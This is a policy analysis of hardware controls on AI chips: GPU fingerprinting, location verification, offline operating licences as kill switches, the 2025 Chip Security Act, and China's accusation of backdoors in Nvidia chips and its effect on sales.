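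Tee and Happel tried to remove the dependence on secret keys. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between any two GPUs, and they used these as a fingerprint. Their program makes a GPU's many processing units race repeatedly to add one to a shared counter. The order in which the units reach the counter differs from chip to chip. The program also takes a starting number, or seed, that changes which parts of each unit take part and how long they wait. A verifier would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before the chip was sold. It would later send one of those seeds that it had not used in an earlier check and compare the result, so an owner could not simply replay an old answer.

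They tested this on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs rented from a cloud company, with ten runs for each of two seeds on every chip, or 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the recorded fingerprints and the other two to test whether they could recognise the chip. The closest match was the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better of two attempts, the match was right every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 percent.

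This result is promising, but picking the right chip out of 24 is far easier than picking it out of hundreds of thousands. Tee and Happel say that they still need to check whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and changes in temperature. Location checks face a more serious difficulty, and so far the fingerprint is much better evidence of which chip replied than of where it was. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, so a run that finished just one percent earlier or later than expected would create an error of 29 milliseconds. That corresponds to 2,900 km, which is more than the distance from Singapore to Guangzhou. Tee and Happel recognise that an owner could hide a move behind an unpredictable running time, or gain distance by making the program run faster.

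### How an operating licence works

An operating licence is meant to make a chip useless to a smuggler without anyone having to find it. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the RAND design has three parts: a licence that grants a certain amount of use, a meter that measures that use, and an action that limits the chip when the allowance runs out. The meter could count energy, data moved to memory or particular kinds of calculation.

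Petrie chose clock cycles, the regular ticks that set the pace of a processor's work. Every AI chip can count them, and they are a good measure of how long it has been running. They indicate almost nothing about what it was computing, but his design did not need that information because it only turns chips on or off. In his example, a licence covers 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At typical AI chip speeds of one to two billion cycles per second, this would last about six to twelve days of continuous use.

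When the chip starts, and again whenever an allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a new licence and checks that:

- the licence names this particular chip, so that nobody can use one licence on a thousand chips;
- its serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before, so that nobody can use it twice;
- the allowance is a sensible number;
- the signature is valid under the regulator's public key, which the chip's firmware contains.

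If the licence is valid, the chip records the licence's serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and works normally until the meter reaches zero. It then halts and checks for another licence. If there is none, it displays an error message and does no computing until it gets one. RAND's version could restrict the chip less, for example by slowing only the transfer of data to memory.

Petrie wanted one or more regulators to sign the licences. He thought chipmakers probably should not sign them, since they might hesitate to refuse a customer for fear of bad publicity. Chipmakers could still deliver the licences through their existing servers. They would also keep considerable power over the system, because they sign the firmware that determines whose licences a chip accepts. The maker's firmware key and the regulator's licence key would both need very strong protection. Someone who stole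 the regulator's key could write licences for smuggled chips, so Petrie suggested requiring signatures from more than one regulator, perhaps two out of three.

The chip does not need an internet connection for any of this, so the researchers call the method offline licensing. An owner could email the regulator a list of chip numbers and load the licences it sent back. In return, the regulator could ask for the owner's name and the chips' location and purpose.

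The practical difficulties are mostly about memory. In the basic design, a chip that loses power loses the rest of its current allowance. The chip must also keep a record of used licences that the owner cannot undo. One method is to burn tiny fuses inside the chip, but Petrie thought that only tens or hundreds might be free. If each licence used up one of a hundred fuses, a chip with a working life of five years would need licences averaging 18 days, or longer if it restarted often. Longer licences are more convenient for the owner but give a smuggler more time before the chip stops.

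### Why an expiring licence is a kill switch by default

A regulator could disable a licensed chip by refusing to renew its license. Knight (2024), in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*, described this as a way to cut off access to AI training. Petrie presents the same power as an advantage because the regulator could stop licensing any chips that a random inspection found to be missing.

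He also suggested that if a new AI system turned out to have very dangerous abilities, regulators could delay licences "more broadly", including for owners who had broken no rule. Fist told Knight that designers could make permission to deploy a model depend on its score in a safety test. Owners might save up licences to guard against such decisions, so Petrie suggested that regulators could demand proof that a chip had used its old licences before they issued more.

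CNAS said that its proposals did not require "secret monitoring of users or insecure 'back doors' on hardware". For licences this is largely right. A licence does not let the issuer enter the machine, read its data or send it commands, and the owner knows about it from the start. But a customer may worry less about intrusion than about being cut off, which the CNAS statement does not address. *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, an opinion article of May 2024, raised this objection a year before the chipmakers' public campaign began. It warned that hardware controls could let a third party monitor how people used chips and shut the chips down remotely, and suggested that the controls might mainly serve commercial interests.

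Unlike ordinary kill switches, licences can also run out on lawful chips, which would begin to stop working if the licensing office lost its key, suffered a cyberattack or fell behind with its paperwork. Storing several licences on each chip would reduce this risk, but it would also slow the regulator's action against smugglers.

### Cost, time and new silicon

The location check and licences differ a good deal in what they would require of a chipmaker. They are easier to compare if one separates Petrie's firmware version of licensing from the hardware version CNAS wanted, in which a dedicated security module blocks any chip without an up-to-date licence.

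| | Delay-based location check | Licence in firmware | Licence in a security module |
|---|---|---|---|
| New silicon | Probably none | None, if the chip already has secure boot and protected memory | Yes |
| Time | About one year | Three months for a first version; within a year to deploy | 18 months to four years of development |
| Main costs | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Development, then a permanent office to issue licences | The same, plus the redesign of the chip |
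| Effect of a mistake | An unnecessary investigation | A lawful chip stops | A lawful chip stops |

The cost figures for location checks come from Avellar and Grunewald. Two years earlier, IAPS had given a lower estimate of less than $1 million to run the whole system for several years. Both sums are small for a large chip company, but they leave out what customers would spend on opening their networks and answering false alarms. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal from rebuilding.tech, also says that location checks could start with little delay, while some other mechanisms may need years of research. It advises BIS to stagger its deadlines accordingly. Industry groups argued in 2026 that even location checks were not yet feasible.

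Petrie's timetable for firmware licences looks almost as short. He inferred from Nvidia's public documents that the H100 already had the necessary security features, and expected the work to be simpler than building Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining. But he acknowledged that the firmware version would be open to physical attacks, and hoped these would be too expensive and unreliable to use on thousands of chips. This version would also depend on the chipmaker never signing flawed firmware, the mistake Nvidia made with its driver in 2021.

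To cover chips already sold, someone would have to persuade or force their owners to install an update that made the chips worse. Petrie suggested that the government could require the update by law, or that owners might have to accept it to keep their warranty or favourable treatment in future purchases. Nvidia, by contrast, had applied its mining limit only to new cards. A location check would also need an update, but the chip would work just as well afterwards.

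CNAS argued that work on secure hardware should begin early because it would take a long time to develop. Once the most powerful chips had the features, governments would not have to use them immediately, but could respond quickly if a new threat appeared. This plan might worry foreign buyers, since nobody could know what a future government would consider a threat.

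## May to July 2025: the Chip Security Act and the industry's first objections

In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location checks for exported AI chips. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work and let the department require such changes later, but it would not itself require kill switches. In July, seven trade associations wrote to a House committee, asking it to consider alternatives to the bill. They objected to compulsory location checks but did not mention kill switches.

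### Foster's two proposals

On 5 May, Bill Foster described to Reuters a plan to track chips and block them from starting up without what amounted to a simple operating licence. The plan would have given the Commerce Department six months to write the rules. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. He acknowledged that he still needed to ask manufacturers how they would implement the plan.

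The senior Republican and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China both supported the idea, but they spoke to Reuters only about location. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the 2024 CNAS proposal, said BIS had "no idea which chips they should be targeting" once the chips were overseas. He said that knowing only a chip's country would let BIS separate the chips that had very probably not been smuggled from those worth investigating.

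When the bill appeared later that month, it kept the location checks and left out the start-up block.

### What the bill would have required

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. A week later Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced a nearly identical bill in the House, with Foster as a co-leader. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported eight sponsors from both parties.

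The bill covered the advanced chips that BIS already controlled, and computers containing them. Within 180 days of enactment, Commerce would have to require these products to have a "chip security mechanism" that could verify their location. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. It had to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment, so no one would have to invent a new method in six months. The requirement applied before a product was exported, re-exported or transferred to someone else within a foreign country. A chip already running in a foreign data centre would not need a mechanism unless it was re-exported or transferred.

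Companies with an export licence would also have to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip:

- was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application;
- had gone to a different user;
- had been the target of tampering, including attempts to fake its location.

A working location check would regularly produce such information, even though the bill did not require companies to look for it. Commerce could also keep a registry of each chip's location and current user, much like the one researchers had proposed in 2023.

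Under the most contested part of the bill, Commerce would have to assess within a year whether chips needed further mechanisms, working with the Defense Department in the Senate version. The assessment would have to cover protection against tampering, ways of checking what a chip was computing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of chips that someone had acquired illegally. It would also have to cover what each method would cost, whether it would slow the chips down, and whether it would create new vulnerabilities. If Commerce found any of the methods appropriate, it would have to make them compulsory within two more years.

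The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* said this meant that American manufacturers would in effect install a kill switch. That overstates the bill, because Commerce could have finished the study and required nothing, but the worry was reasonable. The center pointed out that RAND and CNAS had recently recommended operating licences, so officials would have had an existing design to use. Commerce could have acted without another vote in Congress and for reasons unrelated to smuggling, since the bill let it add mechanisms for any national security or foreign policy objective it considered appropriate. The summary from Senator Tom Cotton's office also referred to establishing requirements after the study, without the "if any" that appears in the bill.

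The bill offered chipmakers few definite benefits in return. Its opening section expressed the hope that security mechanisms would allow "increased flexibility in export controls", and the bill would require Commerce to send Congress recommendations on the subject. CNAS had wanted the government to promise market access in exchange for the features, but the bill would make the features compulsory without guaranteeing that access.

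### The clause on kill switches and geofencing

Supporters of the bill often answered fears of kill switches by quoting one of its clauses. Under this clause, nothing in the act "shall be construed as directing the Secretary of Commerce to" require mechanisms "that may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The clause was not in the original bills, either Cotton's or the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) as Huizenga introduced it. It appears in a 15 July draft replacement for the House bill, so the drafters must have added it during those two months. That draft also relaxed several other provisions.

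| | Bills introduced in May | Draft of 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for location checks | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Examples of acceptable mechanisms | None | On-site audits; certification by a US company that keeps control of the chips; timed replies to a landmark server |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | The act does not direct Commerce to require them |
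| Location hardware built into the chip | Allowed, not singled out | The act does not direct Commerce to require it |
| Products covered | All those in the listed export categories | Only those marketed for AI data centres |
| If foreign rivals gain from the rules | No provision | Commerce may, under certain conditions, waive the requirements |

The clause tells officials and courts how to read the rest of the act. It means that the act would not oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but it does not prevent Commerce from requiring one. A ban would have had to say that the department may not do so. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's point-by-point defence of the bill, is therefore wrong to present the clause as proof that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

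Huizenga kept the clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft of 29 August that would have added the act to the annual defence bill. The draft also dropped checking what chips compute and changing how illegally acquired chips function from the later study. That was arguably a more useful concession than the clause, because Commerce would no longer have been told to study disabling chips, though it could still have studied "any other method" it thought appropriate for preventing unauthorised use. The bill still contained a rule protecting how chips function in March 2026, when FDD Action's *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026) urged a House committee to approve the bill.

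### Evidence that tracking was already possible

The bill depended on the claim that existing technology could verify chips' locations. One piece of evidence was that Google tracked the chips in its own data centres, including those made by other companies, according to Reuters. Tracking can therefore be routine on a very large scale. But Google wants its tracking to work, so this evidence doesn't show that tracking would work against a smuggler trying to defeat it.

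A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 was closer to what the bill needed. *The Chip Security Act* (2025), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, describes how a small team built a delay-based location check for the chip in a few weeks with publicly available software. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the landmark servers ran on Google's commercial cloud service. This suggests that a chipmaker might not have to build its own.

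The foundation says the method's median error is about 60 miles and concludes that it would identify the right country almost every time. That seems too confident for neighbours such as Singapore and Malaysia, since half the estimates would be off by more than 60 miles, but the method would usually be accurate enough to rule out China.

Supporters also quoted Nvidia. AI Frontiers reported in May that the company had recently acknowledged that it would be technically feasible to develop a system for sending "limited telemetry" (measurements a device sends elsewhere), including a chip's location. Two weeks earlier, Reuters had reported that Nvidia publicly claimed it could not track its products after sale. The two statements are compatible if Nvidia had no such system but could have built one. Neither shows how well the system would withstand an owner trying to cheat.

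On 23 July the White House published its AI Action Plan, a list of policies for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The plan asked the Commerce Department and two White House offices to work with industry and "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features" on advanced AI chips, to make sure that the chips were not in "countries of concern". In CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an edition of the plan with comments by the think tank's staff, Caleb Withers agreed that location verification was underexplored.

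The plan gave the idea the support of an administration that otherwise wanted to export more chips. But it asked officials only to explore location checks and set no deadline, so opponents of the bill could support it. In a September letter, the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade body, urged Congress to back the plan's study of location verification instead of the bill (ITI, 2025).

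### Huang's "no evidence"

Two days after Huizenga introduced the House bill, Jensen Huang told Bloomberg in Taipei, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He said Nvidia's newest system, Grace Blackwell, weighed nearly two tons and was too heavy to carry off in a backpack. He also said customers monitored themselves carefully because they knew diversion was not allowed and wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

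The first reason is weak because smugglers shipped chips as ordinary freight, so the chips did not have to fit in backpacks. AI Frontiers cites a Bloomberg investigation into more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Most chips in the known cases were also older models that fit into a normal server. As for the second reason, most customers probably did follow the rules, but a shell company that plans to disappear after one order has little reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia.

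Public evidence of diversion already existed when Huang spoke. The New York Times had found a vendor in Shenzhen arranging a shipment worth more than $100 million, and Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. More evidence followed that summer, including a Financial Times finding, cited by Transformer, that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. In February 2026 David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that "there is chip smuggling", according to the Lokmat Times.

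Huang's statement also fit poorly with Nvidia's claim that it could not track its chips, since a company that cannot see where its products go will find little evidence that they were diverted. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests a less innocent explanation, quoting the White House adviser David Sacks, who said that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Nvidia did earn money on each chip wherever it ended up, but that alone does not show what Huang knew.

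### The trade associations' letter

On 21 July seven associations, including the SIA, TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and the Cybersecurity Coalition, wrote to the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which was responsible for the House bill. Nvidia, AMD and Intel did not sign the letter themselves. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the three had neither openly opposed the bill nor endorsed it, so the associations were in effect making the industry's case for them.

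Unlike Huang, the associations accepted that diversion was a problem. But they argued that new legal requirements for technology should be a last resort, and they wanted Congress to first give enforcement agencies more money. They also wanted NIST to lead a review of whether location checks were feasible and to develop technical standards before Congress required anything.

The letter's footnotes support only two points. The first is that BIS had asked for more resources. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had requested $303 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The second is that Chinese companies could get computing power without smuggling chips, for example by renting it or by flying hard drives full of data to foreign data centres. Both points are true, but neither is a reason to reject location checks. More inspectors would be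 more useful if they knew where to look, and a measure against smuggling can be worthwhile even if it does nothing about rentals. The associations also objected to the checks themselves on grounds of cost, timing, competitiveness and security, but gave no evidence for those objections.

The associations warned of "steep costs" but gave no figures. CSIS, which was sceptical of the bill, cites the same low estimates for firmware and landmark servers that supporters used. It also estimates that designing a leading AI chip costs at least $500 million, so even by the highest estimate, the servers would cost at most 2.5 percent of that each year. Companies would also have to pay for audits, legal work and investigations of false alarms. Nobody seems to have estimated those costs, which could well be larger than the cost of the servers. Still, on the available figures, cost was the weakest of the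 four objections.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argued that chips would need extra components and more power, which would slow AI development. This might be true of new security hardware, but it is hard to see how it applies to a chip that occasionally signs a short message.

The associations had a much better case on timing. They complained that nobody had tested location checks at a global scale or against determined opponents, and that demonstrations in controlled settings did not reflect real data centres. This was correct in July 2025. The 180-day deadline was also very tight. The bill did not require major changes to chips, which CSIS notes take two to three years. But Transformer quotes an IAPS estimate that a firmware update could take "as little as six months", so the deadline would have been realistic only if everything went well. The July draft's one-year limit was easier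 to defend.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the demand for testing a "Catch-22", because the industry opposed deployment and then cited the lack of deployment as a reason to wait. The criticism has some merit, particularly because the associations proposed no deadline for NIST. NIST's *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* had also presented a proof of concept for establishing where cloud servers are in 2015. But Congress could have avoided this problem by requiring a trial in a few countries first, and the bill did not include one.

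The associations also objected that the bill relied on every data centre having a reliable internet connection, when many are deliberately isolated. This is a real problem, but the bill's definition already allowed physical measures, and the July draft named on-site audits as an example. CSIS adds that large cloud companies seldom run all their chips at once, so a chip that does not respond is not necessarily missing. It also repeats critics' claim that owners could easily fool the location check with proxies or artificial delays, but these do not help against a check that only sets a maximum distance.

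**Competitiveness.** The associations said that unproven requirements would undermine trust in American technology. In a September letter, ITI added that Chinese chipmakers could sell their products as "tracking-free", and that some US allies might prefer them to faster American chips. CSIS compares the chips to the F-35 fighter, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland had reconsidered buying, partly because they feared that the United States could control the jet through its software. This is some evidence that buyers care about foreign control, but the comparison fits a kill switch better than a location check, and CSIS says that rising costs also played a part.

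None of these groups named a customer who had refused a chip because of location checks, and such a customer would have had few alternatives. Transformer describes Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, as far behind in both quality and scale. Supporters argued, much as O'Gara and colleagues did, that location checks would open up more markets, but the bill did not commit the government to relaxing any restrictions. Both sides' predictions about buyers were plausible, but in July 2025 neither side had much evidence for them.

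The associations warned that rushed features could introduce security vulnerabilities, but they didn't name any. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy described two. Because manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States, an attacker who broke into the location system might learn where the US government and armed forces kept theirs. Worse, the attacker might use the mechanism to disable the chips.

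The first danger is plausible for any system that collects locations in one place, though a check accurate to 60 miles would reveal much less than an address. The second depends on the design. A delay-based check has no command for stopping a chip, so an attacker would need to find a flaw in the software that answers the signals. Supporters replied that this software would rely on attestation features Nvidia already sold to customers who wanted extra security. Reusing those features lowers the risk, but any new code could still contain mistakes.

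The bill as introduced did not deal with this well. It required Commerce to look for new vulnerabilities when it studied the stronger mechanisms, but required no such examination of the location checks, which would have come first. The July draft added only that the act did not direct Commerce to require anything that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

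## Summer 2025: China's accusation and the fear of losing customers

On 31 July 2025, ten days after the trade associations sent their letter, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The summons seemed to support the chipmakers' warning that foreign customers would stop trusting chips the US government could watch or disable. Nvidia's sales of AI chips in China collapsed that year, mostly because of US export rules and Beijing's own chip policy. The largest Chinese technology companies kept trying to buy from Nvidia.

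### The summons

The regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), said that "serious security issues" with Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. In its statement, quoted by TRT World, the CAC cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported AI chips as grounds for suspicion. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for locating chips and shutting them down remotely were "already mature", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*. Under three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, the CAC told Nvidia to explain the H20's "backdoor security risks" and submit relevant materials.

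The statement did not name the experts or describe a flaw. The announcement had so little detail that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, was "skeptical" that Nvidia had deliberately built in a backdoor, according to a news report that a reader quoted under *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

The lawmakers' proposals, at least, were real. Trivium China's *CAC targets Nvidia's H20 chip over "backdoor" concerns* (2025) mentioned Bill Foster's plan from May and the White House's AI Action Plan, released the week before the summons. But if Congress had to pass a law to add tracking to the chips, that suggests they did not already have it.

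The claim about experts seems to exaggerate what American supporters of tracking had been saying. Experts had told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and Petrie had argued that the H100 had the security features needed for an operating licence. They meant that Nvidia could build these functions quickly from existing parts. A chip that can sign messages does not report its location until somebody writes software to do so. But the supporters' best argument on cost was that most of the parts were already there, and a foreign regulator could easily turn that into an accusation.

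The timing suggests that Beijing may have had other motives too. The Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales only about two weeks earlier, CTV News reported, and American and Chinese officials had just held trade talks in Stockholm, according to Chen in *For Nvidia*. The H20 had been on sale in China until the US government stopped it in April, so the CAC could have raised its concerns earlier. But the American proposals were new. The timing is consistent both with worry about those proposals and with wanting a reason to discourage a purchase that Washington had just allowed.

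In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Chinese specialists also warned that backdoor risks, if proven, would be a huge blow to Nvidia's business worldwide, which is close to what Nvidia itself feared. One of the specialists, Pan Helin, sits on an advisory committee of China's industry ministry.

### Trackers hidden in server shipments

Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips that they thought might be diverted to China. The trackers were not built into the chips. According to *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025), The Nation Thailand's publication of the story, two people with direct knowledge described the practice. Five others in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from Dell and Super Micro that contained Nvidia and AMD chips.

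The trackers were usually in the packaging. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones hidden in the packaging and inside the servers. BIS typically takes part in such operations, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations sometimes do. The method is decades old, and investigators have also used it on aircraft parts. Dell said it was unaware of any such government programme, and Nvidia said, "We don't install secret tracking devices in our products."

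A hidden tracker can follow a server between the factory and the data centre, when the chips are switched off and location checks don't work. But investigators have to suspect a shipment before they can put a tracker in it, and smugglers can look for the device. One person told Reuters they had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers.

The Reuters report gave foreign buyers a better reason for suspicion than the CAC had, because it described actual tracking devices in servers. It also showed that a chipmaker that refuses to build tracking into its chips still cannot promise customers an untracked product, because US officials can add a tracker without its help. Buyers can open a server and search it for trackers, but hardly anyone can search the inside of a chip.

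### The argument about lost customers

The commercial objection to tracking and kill switches is that they would drive away customers. A company or government that buys AI chips will depend on them for years, so it would not want hardware that Washington can watch or switch off. It would buy from a rival such as Huawei instead, even if the rival's chips were somewhat worse. The United States would then lose the revenue, along with the influence it gets from having other countries build their AI on American technology.

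Huang made the point about influence in April 2026, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He was talking about export controls, but the same reasoning applies to anything that drives customers away. Nvidia said in a 2026 filing that developers around the world increasingly use AI models that anyone can download, and that demand for its products could fall if they run those models on competitors' chips. A Chinese company that switched to Huawei might adapt its models to Huawei's chips and then publish them, which would make it easier for users in other countries to switch too.

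The objection does not depend on whether customers' fears are justified, because a customer who wrongly believes that a chip has a kill switch will avoid it just as firmly as one who is right. Transformer could therefore describe tracking and backdoors as the same problem for Nvidia, a lack of trust among overseas customers, even though they are quite different technically. The objection is also testable, because lost trust should reduce sales.

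### Nvidia's sales in China

Customers with headquarters in China or Hong Kong spent $25.0 billion with Nvidia in the financial year that ended in January 2025 and $19.7 billion in the next one, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*. Their share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 19 percent to 9 percent. In the quarter that ended in April 2026, they spent $4.6 billion, compared with $9.7 billion a year earlier, and accounted for less than 6 percent of revenue.

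These totals cover everything Nvidia sells, including graphics cards for video games. They may also include chips that Chinese companies bought for data centres abroad, since Nvidia counts sales by where the customer is headquartered. Sales of the two AI chips at the centre of the dispute are a better measure.

| Quarter ending | Sales in China | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | No H20s | US licence requirement, until mid-July |
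| October 2025 | About $50 million of H20s | Chinese guidance against buying them, with the US terms still unsettled |
| April 2026 | No H200s | US licences only for small amounts, and no Chinese decision on imports |
| July 2026 | Less than $890 million of H200s | Chinese import limits |
| October 2026 | $2.4 billion of chips from the H200's generation | Chinese import limits |

Nvidia's first losses came from US export controls, not tracking. It took a $4.5 billion charge when the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia then sold no H20s to China in the quarter to July. That quarter ended before the CAC issued its summons.

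Nvidia's sales in the following quarter are the best evidence of what the accusation did. In August, Nvidia estimated that it could ship between $2 billion and $5 billion worth of H20s to China that quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved. By then Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending companies notices discouraging use of the chip, with the strongest warnings for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Nvidia sold about $50 million worth. The Chinese campaign against the H20 may therefore have cost Nvidia a few billion dollars in sales that quarter.

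That is probably an upper limit, since other factors also held back orders. The Trump administration had said it would take 15 percent of the proceeds but had not published a rule, so the terms on the American side were not settled either. In November Nvidia blamed geopolitics and growing competition within China for the missing orders, according to VectorShift's summary of the earnings call.

Something similar happened in 2026 with the H200, a much more powerful chip. Nvidia received its first licences in February, but by late April it had no H200 revenue from China and did not know whether Beijing would let the chips in. In July a US official said that deliveries had begun in very small numbers, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). iFeng's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips by late August, although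 the United States had approved up to 100,000 for each Chinese company.

On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned the week before. Caixin thought the new management was clearly more cautious about the Chinese market. So the halt may have had more to do with politics in Washington and changes at Nvidia than with what customers wanted.

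### Bans, industrial policy or fear of tracking

By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company had reported at most $3.3 billion of H200 sales to China by then, or about $5,500 a chip if those sales covered the whole stockpile. Even the much weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics card lists for nearly $12,000. Either the stockpile included many chips that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sold to China, or the sources' figure was too high.

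Whatever the exact number, the shortage was not due to a lack of willing buyers. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial Chinese market, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which US rules still kept out of China, cost more than 20 million yuan. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. That is more than Nvidia's Chinese customers spent in total in any of the three previous financial years.

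These orders came more than a year after the CAC had publicly warned that Nvidia's chips might contain a backdoor. The licensed H200s had also passed through the United States for inspection, where a suspicious customer might think someone had added a tracker. The buyers evidently wanted computing power more than they feared being watched or switched off. They may have been privately worried and bought the chips anyway, but the commercial objection is that customers will stop buying.

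The Chinese government's motives are less clear. Officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models but should prefer Chinese chips for inference, which means running trained models. According to AsiaOne, the H200 is useful for training and has capabilities that Chinese chips cannot yet match. The guidance looks like industrial policy, since a government trying to build up its own chip industry would allow imports where domestic chips were weakest. Fear of kill switches could also explain part of the guidance, because disabling the chips used for inference would immediately interrupt services that people rely on. But it does not explain why officials would allow H200s for training at all.

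Beijing also had reason to worry about depending on American chips even if they had no tracking or kill switch. The United States had stopped H20 sales to China with a licensing rule alone, and it could do the same to the H200. When three bills on chip exports, including the Chip Security Act, were about to go into the US Senate's defence bill in July 2026, the Chinese embassy in Washington complained about damage to supply chains and the politicisation of trade. Its statement, as quoted in Chow (2026), *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, did not mention backdoors.

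Going by the available figures, US restrictions appear to have caused the losses up to July 2025, and Chinese policy most of those over the following year. Fear of tracking may have influenced that policy and certainly provided a public justification for it. There is little sign that this fear changed what Chinese companies wanted to buy.

This should only partly reassure supporters of location checks. The CAC cited a bill that Congress had not passed and functions that Nvidia had not built. If Congress did require tracking, China would have a much stronger argument for keeping American chips out, and a real kill switch would strengthen it further. Nvidia would lose the sales whether or not Beijing sincerely believed the argument.

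### Customers outside China

Chinese demand is a fairly poor guide to demand elsewhere, because Beijing can tell companies what to buy and has its own chip industry to protect. Customers in the Gulf, Europe and South-East Asia would be a better test, because they can choose more freely and the United States wants to keep them. Transformer raises the possibility of an "international exodus from US technology", but names no buyer that has left or threatened to leave.

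Nvidia's accounts provide little evidence either. Customers with headquarters outside the United States, Taiwan and China spent $4.3 billion in the year to January 2026, slightly less than the year before, although Nvidia's total revenue grew by 65 percent. The drop may not reflect less interest abroad, because the totals do not necessarily show who finally uses the chips. If a data centre in Malaysia or France buys its servers from a Taiwanese or American manufacturer, Nvidia may count the sale under Taiwan or the United States. Even better figures would not show how customers would react to having to report where their chips were, because nobody was yet requiring them to do so.

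A buyer who did want to leave would also need another supplier. In 2025 Huawei could make only about 200,000 AI chips a year, according to the Center for AI Safety's campaign page *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, while Chinese companies alone would have bought an estimated 1.8 million H20s. Transformer reported plans to triple China's production of AI chips in 2026. Even so, if Chinese companies are still paying three times the old price for Nvidia servers, Huawei probably has few good chips to spare for customers abroad. The objection may become stronger as Huawei has more chips to export. A kill switch would matter more to a customer deciding what to install over the next ten years than to one who just needs chips this year.

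### Would verified locations allow more exports?

Supporters of the Chip Security Act agreed with chipmakers that American policy could drive customers to Huawei, but they saw the danger in broad export restrictions rather than in tracking. The Center for AI Safety argues that without location checks, BIS has to choose between two bad options. It can restrict exports to many countries, which reduces smuggling but pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, or it can approve more exports and accept that smugglers will divert some of them. If BIS could check where chips were, it could approve more sales with less risk. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise calls the bill essential to spreading American AI technology around the world.

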